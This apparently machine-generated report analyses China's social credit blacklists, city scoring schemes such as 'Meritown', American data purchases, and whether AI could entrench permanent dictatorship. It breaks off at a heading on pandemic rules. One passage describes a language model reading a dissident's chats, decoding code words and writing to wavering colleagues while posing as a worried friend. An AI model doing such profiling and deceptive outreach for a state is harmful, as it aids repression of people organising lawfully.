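# Perceived and Actual Surveillance States, and the Risk of AI-Enabled Authoritarian Lock-In

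## Surveillance, social credit and lock-in: the basic ideas

Mass surveillance is the routine gathering of information about whole populations, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Governments of every kind do it to collect taxes, pay benefits and catch criminals, and some also do it to find political opponents before they can organise. It has become a subject of wide public argument because China began to build what it calls a social credit system, which many people abroad understood as a score for every citizen, and because artificial intelligence became good enough to do watching and reading that once needed people. There is also a smaller literature, much of it by philosophers and AI risk researchers, on whether AI could let a dictatorship last more or less forever.

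### Plan, image and practice

People use "social credit system" to mean an official plan, a popular picture of that plan, or the system that officials actually run. Much of the confusion about China comes from treating one as evidence of another.

China's social credit plan took more than a decade to form. The country's leaders announced the building of a social credit system at a party congress in 2002, and government bodies drafted the first blueprints in 2007. In 2013 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party promised to "commend honesty and punish dishonesty" in a decision on reform, as the political scientist Minxin Pei recounts in the China Leadership Monitor. Seven months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). It complained of food and drug scandals, counterfeit goods, tax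 evasion and academic misconduct, and set goals for government, commerce, society at large and the courts. By 2020 China was to have credit laws and standards, credit records for the whole of society, a market in credit services, and working rewards and punishments. The 2020 goals do not include a single score for each citizen. Much of the detail concerns companies, such as safety records for mines and fireworks makers, tax blacklists and clearly marked prices. Civil servants were also to have "sincerity dossiers".

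The popular picture does have some basis in the same outline, which looks forward to a society in which "keeping trust is glorious and breaking trust is disgraceful" and calls for records on everybody. A reader who took that language to describe a finished system would picture the familiar single score for each person, computed from purchases, friendships and conduct, that controls access to everything. In practice, many separate authorities run a patchwork of compliance records, reward lists and blacklists (official lists of companies and people who have broken a law or ignored a court judgment, with set penalties attached). An official plan is weak evidence about practice in any case, since officials may never carry it out and may also build things they didn't announce.

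The same division exists in the United States, with constitutional law in place of the plan. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and people usually picture a government that must persuade a judge before it looks. Agencies also buy personal data from companies, which this picture leaves out, whereas the usual picture of China includes a system that does not exist. In *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State*, the Yale law professor Balkin (2008) called this buying of data an end-run around the Constitution, since constitutional limits do not bind private firms, which can gather information and sell it to the government. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (2026) describes a democratic state whose observed behaviour can drift away from its formal privacy commitments, partly because of commercial data.

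### Surveillance states and totalitarian states

Balkin defines a surveillance state as one that collects, combines and analyses information about its population as an ordinary method of governing, in order to spot problems, head off threats and deliver services. The definition is deliberately broad. The Domesday Book of 1086, in which William the Conqueror's officials listed England's landholders and their property for taxation, was a precursor, and a welfare state has to know who its pensioners are to pay them. Balkin therefore thought some kind of surveillance state inevitable and asked which kind it would be. An authoritarian surveillance state collects all the information it can and keeps its own workings secret, while a democratic one collects what it needs, discards it when it is no longer needed, and makes its own rules and decisions public.

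The legal scholar Orin Kerr, in *The National Surveillance State*, disagreed that this was a new form of government. Kerr argued that computers have changed how everybody finds out what everybody else is doing, while the government's goals have stayed the same, so the problem is technological. The dispute matters most for choosing remedies. This report relies only on the two scholars' shared point that what governments can find out has changed, which leaves open what rulers want to do with the information.

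Totalitarian rule seeks to control all of public and private life, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mainly seeks to stay in power. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan identify four features of a totalitarian regime. It has eliminated nearly all independent political, economic and social groups; it has a guiding ideology that promises a reachable utopia; it drafts large numbers of people into compulsory organisations; and its leaders' power has no defined limits, so even insiders cannot predict what they will do. An authoritarian regime tolerates some independent groups, lacks an elaborate ideology, mostly prefers its subjects to stay out of politics, and keeps within fairly predictable bounds. Linz and Stepan add a "post-totalitarian" category, in which the state has loosened its control over society and the economy but the party's leading role still cannot be challenged. They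 drew this category from Soviet-type regimes such as Hungary in the 1980s, but it is also useful to keep in mind when reading about China.

Full totalitarianism has been rare. Linz and Stepan examined an annual survey of political rights and civil liberties from 1978 to 1987. After setting aside 42 democracies, they found that only nine of the remaining 125 countries had the worst possible score every year. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates that the most brutal governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this violence to keep power, and used the rest to remake people into willing servants of their rulers. If he is right, the amount of surveillance in a country is a poor measure of how totalitarian it is, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, where the police worked with paper files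 and informers.

### Lock-in, and the worry about AI

Lock-in is a state of affairs so well protected against change that it is likely to last for centuries or indefinitely. *Here Are The Pathways* uses the word similarly, for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. *What is lock-in?* collects several variants of the definition, including one that ties lock-in to a "singleton", a world with a single decision-maker at the top whose values never change.

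The term "lock-in" is still hard to define. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that "locked in" suggests a condition nobody can escape, which excludes rulers who could change course at any time but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes suddenly narrows. That definition covers more cases but has no sharp boundary. The plainer sense, a condition nobody can escape, is more useful for asking whether a dictatorship could become permanent.

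Lock-in and totalitarianism can come apart. *Persistent Path-Dependence* imagines a lasting dictatorship with no need to watch anyone, because its rulers have designed a population that sincerely approves of them. And totalitarian regimes have so far not been locked in. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, all of them have given way to outside force, resistance at home or a gradual drift in values. (North Korea, in its eighth decade, is an awkward case for that generalisation.)

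The worry is that AI could prevent those endings. Dictators have always depended on other people to inform, censor, police and fight for them, and those people tire, take bribes, change sides and die. Software that did this work would remove much of that dependence. Dictators also die, and their successors often want something different, but a sufficiently advanced system might carry a ruler's aims forward unchanged after the ruler's death. MacAskill imagines a 1950s Stalin who could copy his own mind and staff the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without foreign interference, it is hard to see who would overthrow him. Nobody can build such a thing today, and the argument depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

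### From data to lasting control

For surveillance to lock in authoritarian rule, a state must collect data, link it to particular people, judge what they are doing or are likely to do, act on those judgements, and make the arrangement last. A government can be very good at one of these steps and poor at the next.

In an invented case, Lena works in a warehouse in a city of five million people. Her employer has paid no wages for three months, and she starts talking to colleagues about a march to city hall. Her country's government treats unapproved marches as a threat.

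At first, Lena's activities look ordinary. She posts in a chat group, carries a phone that reports its position to the network, walks past cameras and buys forty metres of white cloth. To collect any of this, the government needs access to the chat company's servers, the camera feeds or a firm that sells location data. If she does her planning in a colleague's kitchen and everyone leaves their phones at home, the government needs an informer there.

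If the state gets the records, it still has to establish that a nickname, a phone registered by Lena's cousin, a bank card and a blurred face all belong to one woman at one address. Compulsory real-name registration makes this easy, but it is hard when databases spell names differently or use different identity numbers. Balkin thought that forgetting used to protect people, since most onlookers at a protest did not know who the protesters were and soon forgot them. Cheap storage and face recognition remove that protection. Lena's colleagues can also expose her unintentionally, because records of their contacts reveal something about her even when her own records are sparse.

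The government must then work out what she is doing. Thousands of people in the city are angry about pay, and nearly all of them will only complain. Suppose 500 residents are organising something, and a detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 5 million or so residents. It will flag 450 organisers and produce about 50,000 false positives (people flagged wrongly), so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged will be organisers. These figures are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem, because even a small error rate can produce far more false positives than correct results. A state that is willing to frighten innocent people can tolerate these errors up to a point.

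At some point, someone has to do the frightening. An officer must visit Lena, her manager must threaten her job, or the railway must refuse to sell her a ticket on the day. This takes staff who will follow orders, and 50,000 names would require a great many of them. A government that intervenes before the march is practising preventive repression, which uses intelligence, surveillance and intimidation to stop opposition before it acts. Pei, who has written a book on the subject, explained the idea to Kuo in *The Sentinel State* (2024) by contrasting it with repression after the fact. He told another interviewer, Parete, that the most sophisticated dictatorships, including China's, rely heavily on prevention. When prevention works, it leaves very little trace. If two polite officers come to tea and Lena calls off the march, there is no crowd or arrest to count.

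Stopping Lena this spring does not stop her successors for the next century. A regime can lose control in many ways: organisers learn which channels to avoid, some of the police have relatives in the warehouse, and the ruler grows old or loses a war. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any given year has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred years (0.99^100) and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to average about 0.07%. Skilful policing lowers the risk from protest, but lock-in would also require protection against coups, succession fights, foreign armies and rulers changing their minds.

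### AI that classifies and AI that reads

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different technologies. One is the classifier, which takes an input and returns an answer of a fixed kind. Face recognition is the best-known example. The software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares the list with those it has stored, and reports the closest match and how close it is. In Lena's case, it could establish that she was in a certain café at twenty to seven, but not whether she was planning a march or having dinner.

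A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise, judge and write at scale. An operator could give it the messages from Lena's chat group and learn that she proposed Saturday, that "picnic" seems to mean the march, and that two colleagues are wavering. The operator could then have it write to those two in the voice of a worried friend. An older keyword filter would have missed the code word and flagged everyone who mentioned the month of March. So classifiers help mainly with linking, while language models help with judging and some kinds of action. The two kinds of tool are starting to overlap, since camera makers such as China's Hikvision now offer systems that find footage matching a typed description.

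The difference matters because people have been doing the reading and judging. According to the introduction to an interview by Cheung (2024), Pei argues that political control in China owes less to face recognition and satellite tracking than to the people who staff a Leninist surveillance state. If Pei is right, the best-known surveillance technology has not been the decisive one, and a machine that takes over some of the reading and judging could matter more than another hundred million cameras. A language model can still mistake a joke for a plan, and somebody would still have to go to Lena's door.

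### Why China and the United States, and two ways to go wrong

China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, both hold enormous quantities of personal data, and each has a surveillance system that differs from its reputation. They are fairly comparable in how they collect and link data, since a location record is much the same in Shanghai as in Chicago. They are less comparable in what a government may do to a person with that record and how long that government can stay in power. China has a single ruling party, which controls the courts and censors the press. The State Council's outline mentions supervision by local people's congresses and by public opinion, but neither can remove the party from power. American voters can remove a government, judges can rule against it, and reporters can publish what they find.

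Those checks work only if people use them. Balkin, writing about the Bush years, thought that the courts had already greatly weakened the Fourth Amendment, and that Congress was likely to supervise the executive seriously only under divided government. An American agency that buys location data may be acquiring some of the same data as China's political police, although it is not doing what they do. How much that matters depends on how well the checks work.

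People make two opposite errors about social credit. Some take the mythical citizen score as proof that total control already exists. They assume, on the basis of a plan and a rumour, that linking, judging and acting are solved problems for 1.4 billion people, which makes permanent dictatorship look like a small further step. Others, usually after learning that the score is a myth, conclude that there was never much to fear. But the system Pei describes, with its informers and police visits to people's homes, would continue if Beijing abolished social credit tomorrow. The absence of a score today is also weak evidence of what a government could do once software does the reading that now takes up its officers' time.

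## How China's social credit system works

Under China's national social credit system, when a tax office, court or food inspector finds that a company or person has broken a rule, agencies that had no part in the case also treat the offender worse. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, distinguishes four things called social credit: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government-run register of financial credit, commercial scores from technology firms, and city programmes that reward and punish residents. The blacklists and the records behind them are the core of the national system.

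China's social credit system creates few duties of its own. It tracks compliance with existing laws and adds penalties for breaking them, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. The system mainly targets companies, but it also covers individuals, non-governmental organisations and government departments. Communist Party organisations are exempt.

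### A company that cheats on its taxes

Suppose a furniture maker hides part of its sales from the tax office. Inspectors find out and order it to pay the missing tax, a late fee and a fine. If the offence is serious enough, the office also puts the company on a public list of major tax offenders. The formal notice comes with a letter explaining how to get off the list, according to Liu (2026), in *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用*.

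The record carries the company's identification number, which is valid nationwide. This matters because serious offenders used to be able to move elsewhere and start again. The record goes to a national sharing platform and appears on Credit China, a public website where customers, banks and rivals can look the company up. The company's file also holds its registration details, permits, earlier penalties and any entries on other lists. An official said at a press conference that the platform had gathered more than 80.7 billion records from 180 million business entities by April 2025 (Xinhua, *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development*, 2025). That is an average of almost 450 records per business, so the great majority are presumably routine paperwork rather than offences.

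Other agencies then act on the entry. A guide by the law firm CMS, current to April 2026, lists slower or restricted approvals, more inspections, exclusion from government contracts and, for some offences, a ban on entering a market or industry. The company also loses its place on any reward list (a "redlist"), even if an unrelated agency put it there. When authorities blacklist a company for severe offences, they can also punish its legal representative and whoever was directly responsible.

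The furniture maker can object through Credit China, but that leads only to a check for errors, omissions, expired entries and mismatches with the original decision. Under this procedure, only the authority that made the decision reviews its substance, so a company that thinks the inspectors were wrong has to raise it with the inspectors' own office.

How long the entry stays public depends on how grave it is. CMS sorts entries into three levels, following the national credit repair measures that took effect on 1 April 2026:

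| Level | How long the entry stays public | When the company can apply for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 1 to 3 years | After 1 year |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | After 3 months |
| 3 (least severe) | Usually not public; 3 months at most | Once it has met its legal obligations |

To apply, the company submits proof that it has corrected the problem and a written promise about its future conduct. If it never applies, a level 1 or level 2 entry comes down automatically when the maximum period ends. These terms are milder than those MERICS described in 2021, when serious offenders could stay on some lists indefinitely.

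Most tax offenders seem to stay on the tax offices' public list until their time runs out. In the first nine months of 2026, tax offices removed 12,028 offenders from the list, and only 1,219 of them left early through credit repair. Those 1,219 had paid 1.355 billion yuan in tax, late fees and fines, or about 1.1 million yuan each on average. Early repairs were up 31% on the year before, and Liu reports that tax offices now tell companies about the option instead of waiting for them to ask.

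Credit repair ends the penalties for an offence but does not erase the record of it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *市场监督管理信用修复管理办法* (2025), which governs repair for offences against market rules, requires officials to stop displaying the offence and lift the related restrictions. According to Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), the underlying record remains, but its status changes from "not repaired" to "repaired". An official or lender who can see the full file may therefore still learn of the offence.

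### A debtor who ignores a court

A court in Huzhou, in Zhejiang province, ordered a company to repay a loan of just over 900,000 yuan with interest, and made a person surnamed Yan jointly liable. The court found nothing it could seize and closed that round of enforcement, but an order restricting Yan's spending stayed in force. Such an order forbids nine kinds of spending, according to People's Court Daily's *花式”逃债终落空 司法“亮剑”拒执犯罪* (2026), including plane tickets, soft sleeper berths, any seat on the fastest class of train, and holidays. Yan flew and took the fast trains anyway, and collected more than 290,000 yuan through WeChat accounts, some of them in other people's names, without telling the court. Yan was detained for a time but still did not pay. Prosecutors then brought charges, and Yan, who had previous convictions, was sentenced to eighteen months in prison.

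The spending order and the blacklist of judgment defaulters are separate measures, and a debtor can be subject to both. The Supreme People's Court started the blacklist in 2013. It is online and shows defaulters' names and partly masked identity numbers, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026). Courts are meant to reserve it for people who can pay but won't. Under the policy in *最高人民法院工作报告* (Supreme People's Court, 2026), the court's annual report to the national legislature, debtors who really have no assets stay off the list, and those who are willing and might be able to pay can get a grace period.

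Courts made about 2.34 million listings in 2025 and removed about 2.67 million through credit repair, according to Huanqiu's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (2026). Both figures count listings, so the same person can appear more than once. The number of people on the list at any one time is less certain. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, an essay written after June 2024, puts it at about nine million citizens, or about 0.6% of the population.

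The work report says the number fell by 5.2% in 2025, but this could refer either to everyone on the list or to new listings. New listings seem more likely, because the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026), an October release of court statistics, describes a 1.04% fall in new listings as continuing a trend that began in 2023. Neither document gives a total for blocked air and rail tickets.

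The travel ban is also easier to evade than its reputation suggests. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu who kept buying air and high-speed rail tickets in breach of a spending order, took 25 trips abroad, and made more than 100 large transfers through the bank cards of his wife's parents. A fully connected system would have stopped Gu at the first booking. The court publicises cases like these to frighten other debtors, so they show that evasion is possible but not how common it is. In Shanghai, the ban failed to stop another debtor from flying, but a court used the flights as a clue and uncovered a scheme to avoid paying several hundred million yuan.

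China's top court says the pressure has led 18.85 million debtors to pay since the blacklist began, but some of them would have paid anyway, and the count doesn't show how many. Debtors can still evade payment. In the first nine months of 2026, courts fully enforced only about 40% of the cases in question and recovered about half of the money. They also convicted 3,413 people of refusing to carry out judgments, 9% more than in the same period of 2025.

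### The rules since 2014

The State Council's 2014 outline left "credit" undefined. Over the next few years, government departments agreed to share data, and joint punishment became official doctrine. Its slogan, which Chinese officials and economists still use, was "one breach of trust, restrictions everywhere." Agencies and cities applied the "credit" label to whatever they were trying to enforce at the time. Some cities targeted people who ate on the subway, and during the pandemic some blacklisted residents for not wearing a mask.

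Chinese legal scholars objected strongly, arguing that credit should mean paying debts and obeying regulations, that minor misbehaviour should count for little, and that the blacklists restricted citizens' rights without justification. The central government partly agreed. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that helps lead the system, ordered that local points schemes for residents could give rewards but not penalties.

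In December 2020 the State Council set limits on the blacklists. An offender now counted as severely untrustworthy only if they had seriously broken the law and had also endangered health and safety, disrupted the market or failed in a national defence duty. MERICS considered the new definitions clearer but still open to flexible interpretation.

The NDRC published a draft Social Credit Law in November 2022. The China Story criticised the draft, saying it looked as if the commission had asked every government body for ideas and pasted them into one document. An NDRC action plan called for faster progress in 2024. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed it as "not yet enacted" on 17 January 2026, and CMS knew of no further news by April.

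The authorities use two periodically revised documents rather than a law. A national catalogue sets out what information may go into public credit records, and a companion list sets out the permitted penalties. The list mostly takes existing penalties from other rules and matches them to the misconduct that triggers them. According to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), the 2026 editions came out around the start of April, with 13 categories of information and 14 kinds of penalty. They replaced the 2025 editions and are valid for two years. The documents give companies something definite to check, though officials can change them far more easily than a statute.

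In March 2025, the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council issued the broadest recent policy, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), which contains 23 measures. It calls for a single social credit system with common rules for every type of organisation and person, and for combining government and market credit information. Government departments that break promises to investors or contractors are also to get their own records and lose access to some public funds, pilot projects and awards. If enforced, this could be the most useful part of the document for businesses that local officials have cheated.

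Newer blacklists have more formal procedures than, for example, a pandemic-era blacklist for people without masks. *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成* (Ni, 2026) summarises the rules that China's financial regulator began applying to its own blacklist on 1 October 2026. The grounds for listing are obtaining loans by fraud, obtaining licences by deception or bribery, and committing offences that led an institution to lose its licence. The regulator must warn the target beforehand and let it respond. After a year, those who meet three conditions can ask to be removed early.

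### Why the parts never joined up

Companies, like citizens, have no unified score. More than 40 authorities and organisations now help develop the corporate system, according to CMS. In 2021, MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in social credit as a whole, some with conflicting aims.

The parts of the social credit system differ so much largely because nobody defined the system as a whole. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, one replied, "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?" China's central government often sets a broad direction and lets local officials work out the details, which can be a sensible way to experiment. But a shared database requires everyone to record the same things in the same format. If one city blacklists a polluter for an offence that another city ignores, merging their records produces a file that is misleading as well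 as incomplete.

Rivalry between government departments made this worse. They are notoriously unwilling to share information, and each brought its own interests to a project that touched nearly every field of regulation. Vincent Brussee's 2023 book on social credit, one of The China Story's sources, is subtitled *The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire*. Technology companies had far richer data on how people behave, but the authorities eventually kept them out of the official system. Alibaba's financial arm ran its own score, Sesame Credit, which used shopping habits and friends' scores. The central bank refused it a credit licence in 2017 because the same group was assessing borrowers, lending to them, handling their payments and running the shops. Sesame Credit still exists as a voluntary product.

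The data was poor. For some sectors' blacklists, only 10% to 25% of records reached the central databases, and even the best-standardised databases didn't get above 90%. MERICS found a foreign company with a serious offence on one official platform and no trace of it on another. Some model cities uploaded their lists as spreadsheets, news items or images. Many of these cities each reported having collected over a billion pieces of information, but MERICS's check found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. The 2025 total of 80.7 billion records calls for similar caution, because a total that large can still leave out the information an inspector needs.

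The China Story also blames a shortage of money. It gives less detail on this than on the other causes, but it is plausible that a local government with a tight budget would see little reason to spend on a scheme that Beijing may redefine next year.

The judgment defaulter list belongs to a single institution, the Supreme People's Court, and has a clear purpose. It works much better than the rest of the social credit system, and it accounted for between 70% and 90% of blacklistings in the 28 cities that the government had chosen as models. The central bank's loan register, which also has a single owner and a defined job, has kept developing too. This suggests that technology wasn't the main obstacle, since ordinary databases were enough where one institution owned the data and knew what it was for.

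Most of the figures on missing data date from 2021 or earlier, so the gaps may have narrowed since. But they had not closed by April 2025, when experts told Xinhua that the 23 measures would help with fragmented rules and data silos.

### The harm a patchwork can do

A disorderly system can be worse than an orderly one for the people subject to it, because it's hard to obey rules that change from city to city or to correct a record you don't know exists. In a survey by a Chinese newspaper, 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

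Vague offences are part of the problem. Ningbo, a port city near Shanghai, allowed its environmental officials to blacklist companies for any violation they "believed" should count. After an Anqing resident shared footage online of an ambulance collecting somebody who was thought to have Covid, officials there blacklisted the resident for "causing panic". In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had introduced compulsory teaching in Mandarin. This last case is plainly political, although the national system's stated purpose does not cover language protests.

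Penalties can also affect parts of life unrelated to the offence. One court barred people from leaving the country over a debt of less than 600 yuan, about 85 US dollars. Some state schools refused places to children because their parents were on the defaulter list. Joint punishment is partly designed to work this way. The economist Dong Ximiao told Ni that the financial regulator's new blacklist will deter serious misconduct because a breach in one place brings restrictions everywhere. But it is hard to judge whether a penalty is proportionate when it has no connection to the offence. Another economist, Lou Feipeng, expects the new list to restrain finance workers for their whole careers, even though they can apply to leave it after a year.

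Most of the worst examples come from the pandemic or from before the limits of December 2020, and few people are affected. In the 28 model cities, blacklists covered just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the population. The blacklists therefore do not run everyone's daily life, but this is weaker evidence that the system is fair. Well after the reforms, The China Story still found that the defaulter list had severe penalties with little regard for proportion, and cited companies that were listed over fines of just 500 yuan.

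Under the reforms, officials are also supposed to penalise only breaches of the law, which protects people only as far as Chinese law does. That law includes censorship rules and restrictions on independent organisations, so a lawful social credit system would enforce those too. MERICS concluded that political surveillance is carried out by other, more secretive police systems rather than by social credit. However, social credit already includes a list of people whom airlines and railways must turn away, and the government could add other people to it.

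### Plans to integrate the system and add AI

China has no single credit score for companies, but it may soon have one. In April 2026 the State Council's General Office issued a plan for a combined evaluation of companies' credit status. The plan provides for common evaluation rules, standard channels for publishing the results and more data sharing between authorities, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). CMS expects a unified rating and score to follow later, drawing on the separate ratings that tax, customs and other agencies already give.

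The plan's main stated purpose is to help small firms borrow. The government already uses company records to support lending. By February 2025, lenders had made loans worth 37.3 trillion yuan through a national platform that provides those records. The combined rating would cover companies, not citizens, but creating it would require agencies to solve many of the data-sharing problems that have so far kept the system fragmented.

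Regulators are also trying to predict misconduct through "credit risk management", which combines data on a company into an index of how likely it is to break the rules and how much damage that would do. A medicine factory therefore ranks as a greater risk than a classical music company with the same record. Regulators use the index to set how many random inspections a company gets, and it carries no formal punishment. Some trials have used dubious signals, such as social media comments, which a competitor could fake, or the age of the company's legal representative, with younger representatives counted as riskier.

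In November 2026 the news agency IANS, relying on the South China Morning Post, reported on a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. Most of the article, *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), concerns what could happen. Lin argues that AI could help agencies assess risks and work more efficiently, but could also lead to opaque decisions, discrimination and large-scale surveillance, especially if officials build detailed profiles from people's digital traces. Lin also points out that a rating may affect how hospitals, lenders and government programmes treat someone even if it leaves that person's legal rights formally untouched. The proposed safeguards are transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on official power.

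The one working system in IANS's account is a platform in Anhui province that combines government databases to find people on low incomes and get welfare to them. The platform links data about individuals, but it isn't a blacklist, and the account mentions no score or penalty. Lin also describes social ratings in general as using data mining to turn people's online and offline activity into numbers. But MERICS found in 2021 that the official system was the least digitised of China's monitoring projects and depended on human investigations, reports and decisions. A revision of the Administrative Penalties Law that year included a clause meant to ensure that people evaluate evidence collected by machines.

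In 2025 the State Council called for gradually introducing AI into government services. Large language models could already help with some of the social credit system's practical problems, for instance by reading a city's badly formatted lists and matching the companies on them to national identification numbers. They would help much less when a ministry refuses to hand over its data or when two cities disagree about what counts as an offence.

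## City schemes that score residents

China's national system does not give people personal scores, but some cities do, though most never have. These city schemes award residents points for listed good acts, and the original versions also deducted points for bad ones. They are the closest thing to the score that people abroad imagine, and a few were about as intrusive as the rumours.

### How many cities tried it

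In 2010, Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, became the first to score its residents, according to Caixin Global (2019), a Chinese business news service. County officials blamed slow growth partly on local manners. The party committee published a book that described the population as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious", according to *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025), a doctoral thesis on social credit. Each resident started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points for 29 listed acts. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation and 100 for spreading misinformation. Those with more than 970 points got an A and those with fewer than 600 got a D. Officials were supposed to consult the grades when awarding licences, contracts and welfare. In March the county published residents' names, addresses and scores on the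 front page of the local newspaper.

Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for its investigations, wrote a scathing report on Suining's scheme. Other critics compared the scheme to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war. Knight found that the county then dropped some of the deductions and hid the details from the press but kept the scheme, although English-language accounts often say it was closed.

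Researchers disagree about how many places followed. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas counted 19 local systems in about 330 cities, according to SCCEI's summary of their 2024 paper, *Trusting by Numbers*. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56, including 55 city systems and one for the whole province of Hainan. The difference probably comes from what each pair counted. The 19 combine rewards with punishments, while the 56 mostly offer rewards, and a few, such as Hohhot's, had no clear scoring method when Chen and Grossklags looked.

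A much larger figure, 650, also circulates, but it covers city social credit schemes of all kinds, and many of those presumably never scored a person. The figure comes from Knight, as reported by the business magazine The Wire China, and refers to the schemes Beijing was tracking around 2019. The political scientist Genia Kostka told the magazine that only half of the 62 pilot projects in one of her studies were developed enough by 2022 to track individuals as well as companies. She thinks many local governments built them to impress their superiors. Knight found that the assessors who rank cities on social credit actively encouraged point schemes, which gave local governments a reason to do so.

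### Meritown's 389 rules

The most detailed study of a working scheme is Liu and Rona-Tas's account of "Meritown", their name for a county-level city of one million people in northeast China. The city has a reputation as a national model. Its scheme tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in China, so it shows how far a Chinese city has gone but is not typical of Chinese cities' schemes.

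Liu and Rona-Tas worked mainly from Meritown's 2019 regulation, which sets out the rules and their point values. They also analysed 45 other local policy documents that mention credit, observed three communities during fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, and did over 100 interviews with residents and officials. They compared the rules with two databases of Chinese laws and regulations to find out which ones went beyond existing law.

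Every adult in Meritown has a score linked to their national identity number. It starts at 1,000 points, which is level A, and there are eight levels from AAA down to D. Of the 389 rules, 124 reward good behaviour and 265 punish bad behaviour. Residents earn points through donations, volunteering, work for the government, official honours and reporting problems. Committing any of 71 "severe" offences lowers a resident's level at once, regardless of their points. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA straight to B. Residents can appeal online.

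This example uses Meritown's own point values to show how points add up. Sun, a fictional resident, teaches at a public school in the city during the first year of the pandemic.

| What Sun does | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the year | | 1,000 |
| Takes part in disease control work | +100 | 1,100 |
| Goes out without a mask | −10 | 1,090 |
| Moonlights as a private tutor | −20 | 1,070 |
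| Volunteers for 50 hours | +10 | 1,080 |
| Abuses a family member | −50 | 1,030 |

Sun finishes the year 30 points ahead, despite the abuse. Someone with no pandemic bonus could cancel the same abuse with 300 hours of volunteering, worth 50 points, or nearly six hours a week for a year. (Ten hours earns 2 points, which would make 300 hours worth 60, so the city seems to have more than one rate.) A court would consider what Sun intended and how serious the abuse was, whereas the scheme subtracts 50 points and lets anything else worth 50 offset the penalty.

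### Petitioners

Political acts make up the largest share of the severe offences in Meritown's rules, at 25%, or about 18 of 71, though they are not the most common offences overall. Economic offences and a category the researchers call "unspecified" account for 20% each, defying authority for 15%, and disorderly conduct and moral failings for 10% each.

Of the political offences, 67% concern petitioning, which means taking a grievance to a government office. Chinese law allows this, but local officials often discourage it. Under Meritown's rules, a villager who petitions over a land seizure could lose standing for using an official channel, and residents who fall to level D face police monitoring. This is the clearest case in the study of a points scheme penalising political activity. It penalises a specific act, whereas the popular picture is of a computer detecting disloyal opinions. Petitioners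 give their names when they complain, so officials need no technology to identify them.

Most of the other rules repeat existing law. Laws or regulations already penalised 83% of the severe offences and 66% of offences overall. The city gave itself powers over conduct that no law covered in the remaining third, or about 90 of the 265 punishable acts. Many of the indicators are also vague, which lets officials decide case by case what counts.

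### Who keeps the score, and on whom

Banks and agencies such as the traffic police supply some of Meritown's data. The scheme records everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of their rubbish, only if staff of village and residential committees report it. Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province with a very similar scheme, sent out grassroots officials and volunteers with clipboards. In its villages, scorekeepers used calculators and put little red stars and flags beside people's names on public noticeboards, according to South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*.

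People who collect data this way have their own reasons to record some things and omit others. *Governing Everything*, a University of California San Diego dissertation on the Meritown scheme, concludes that officials' need for evidence of good governance shaped the records more than residents' behaviour did. Agencies produced data only about certain groups and for selected purposes, so the dissertation compares the result to a zoo rather than the wild. Data collection, the first step in the chain from data to lasting control, was therefore Meritown's weakest. A language model could process the committees' reports much faster, but the reports would be just as selective.

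Most of the rules apply to everyone, but government and military personnel face the most detailed ones. Government staff can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to a client. They also have more ways to earn points, and must gain some every year to stay eligible for promotion. Since 2020, only volunteering has counted towards this requirement. The score therefore mattered more to ambitious officials than to ordinary residents, who could ignore it with few consequences. The local party secretary and the mayor jointly supervise the office that runs the scheme, so they can use it to discipline their own staff as well as the public.

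Rural residents do worst, facing 28% of the penalties and getting 6% of the reward opportunities, while urban residents face 12% of the penalties and get 48% of the opportunities. These shares presumably describe the rules aimed at particular groups, since most rules cover the whole population. A farmer who behaves as well as a city clerk would still tend to get a lower score.

### New rules for the pandemic

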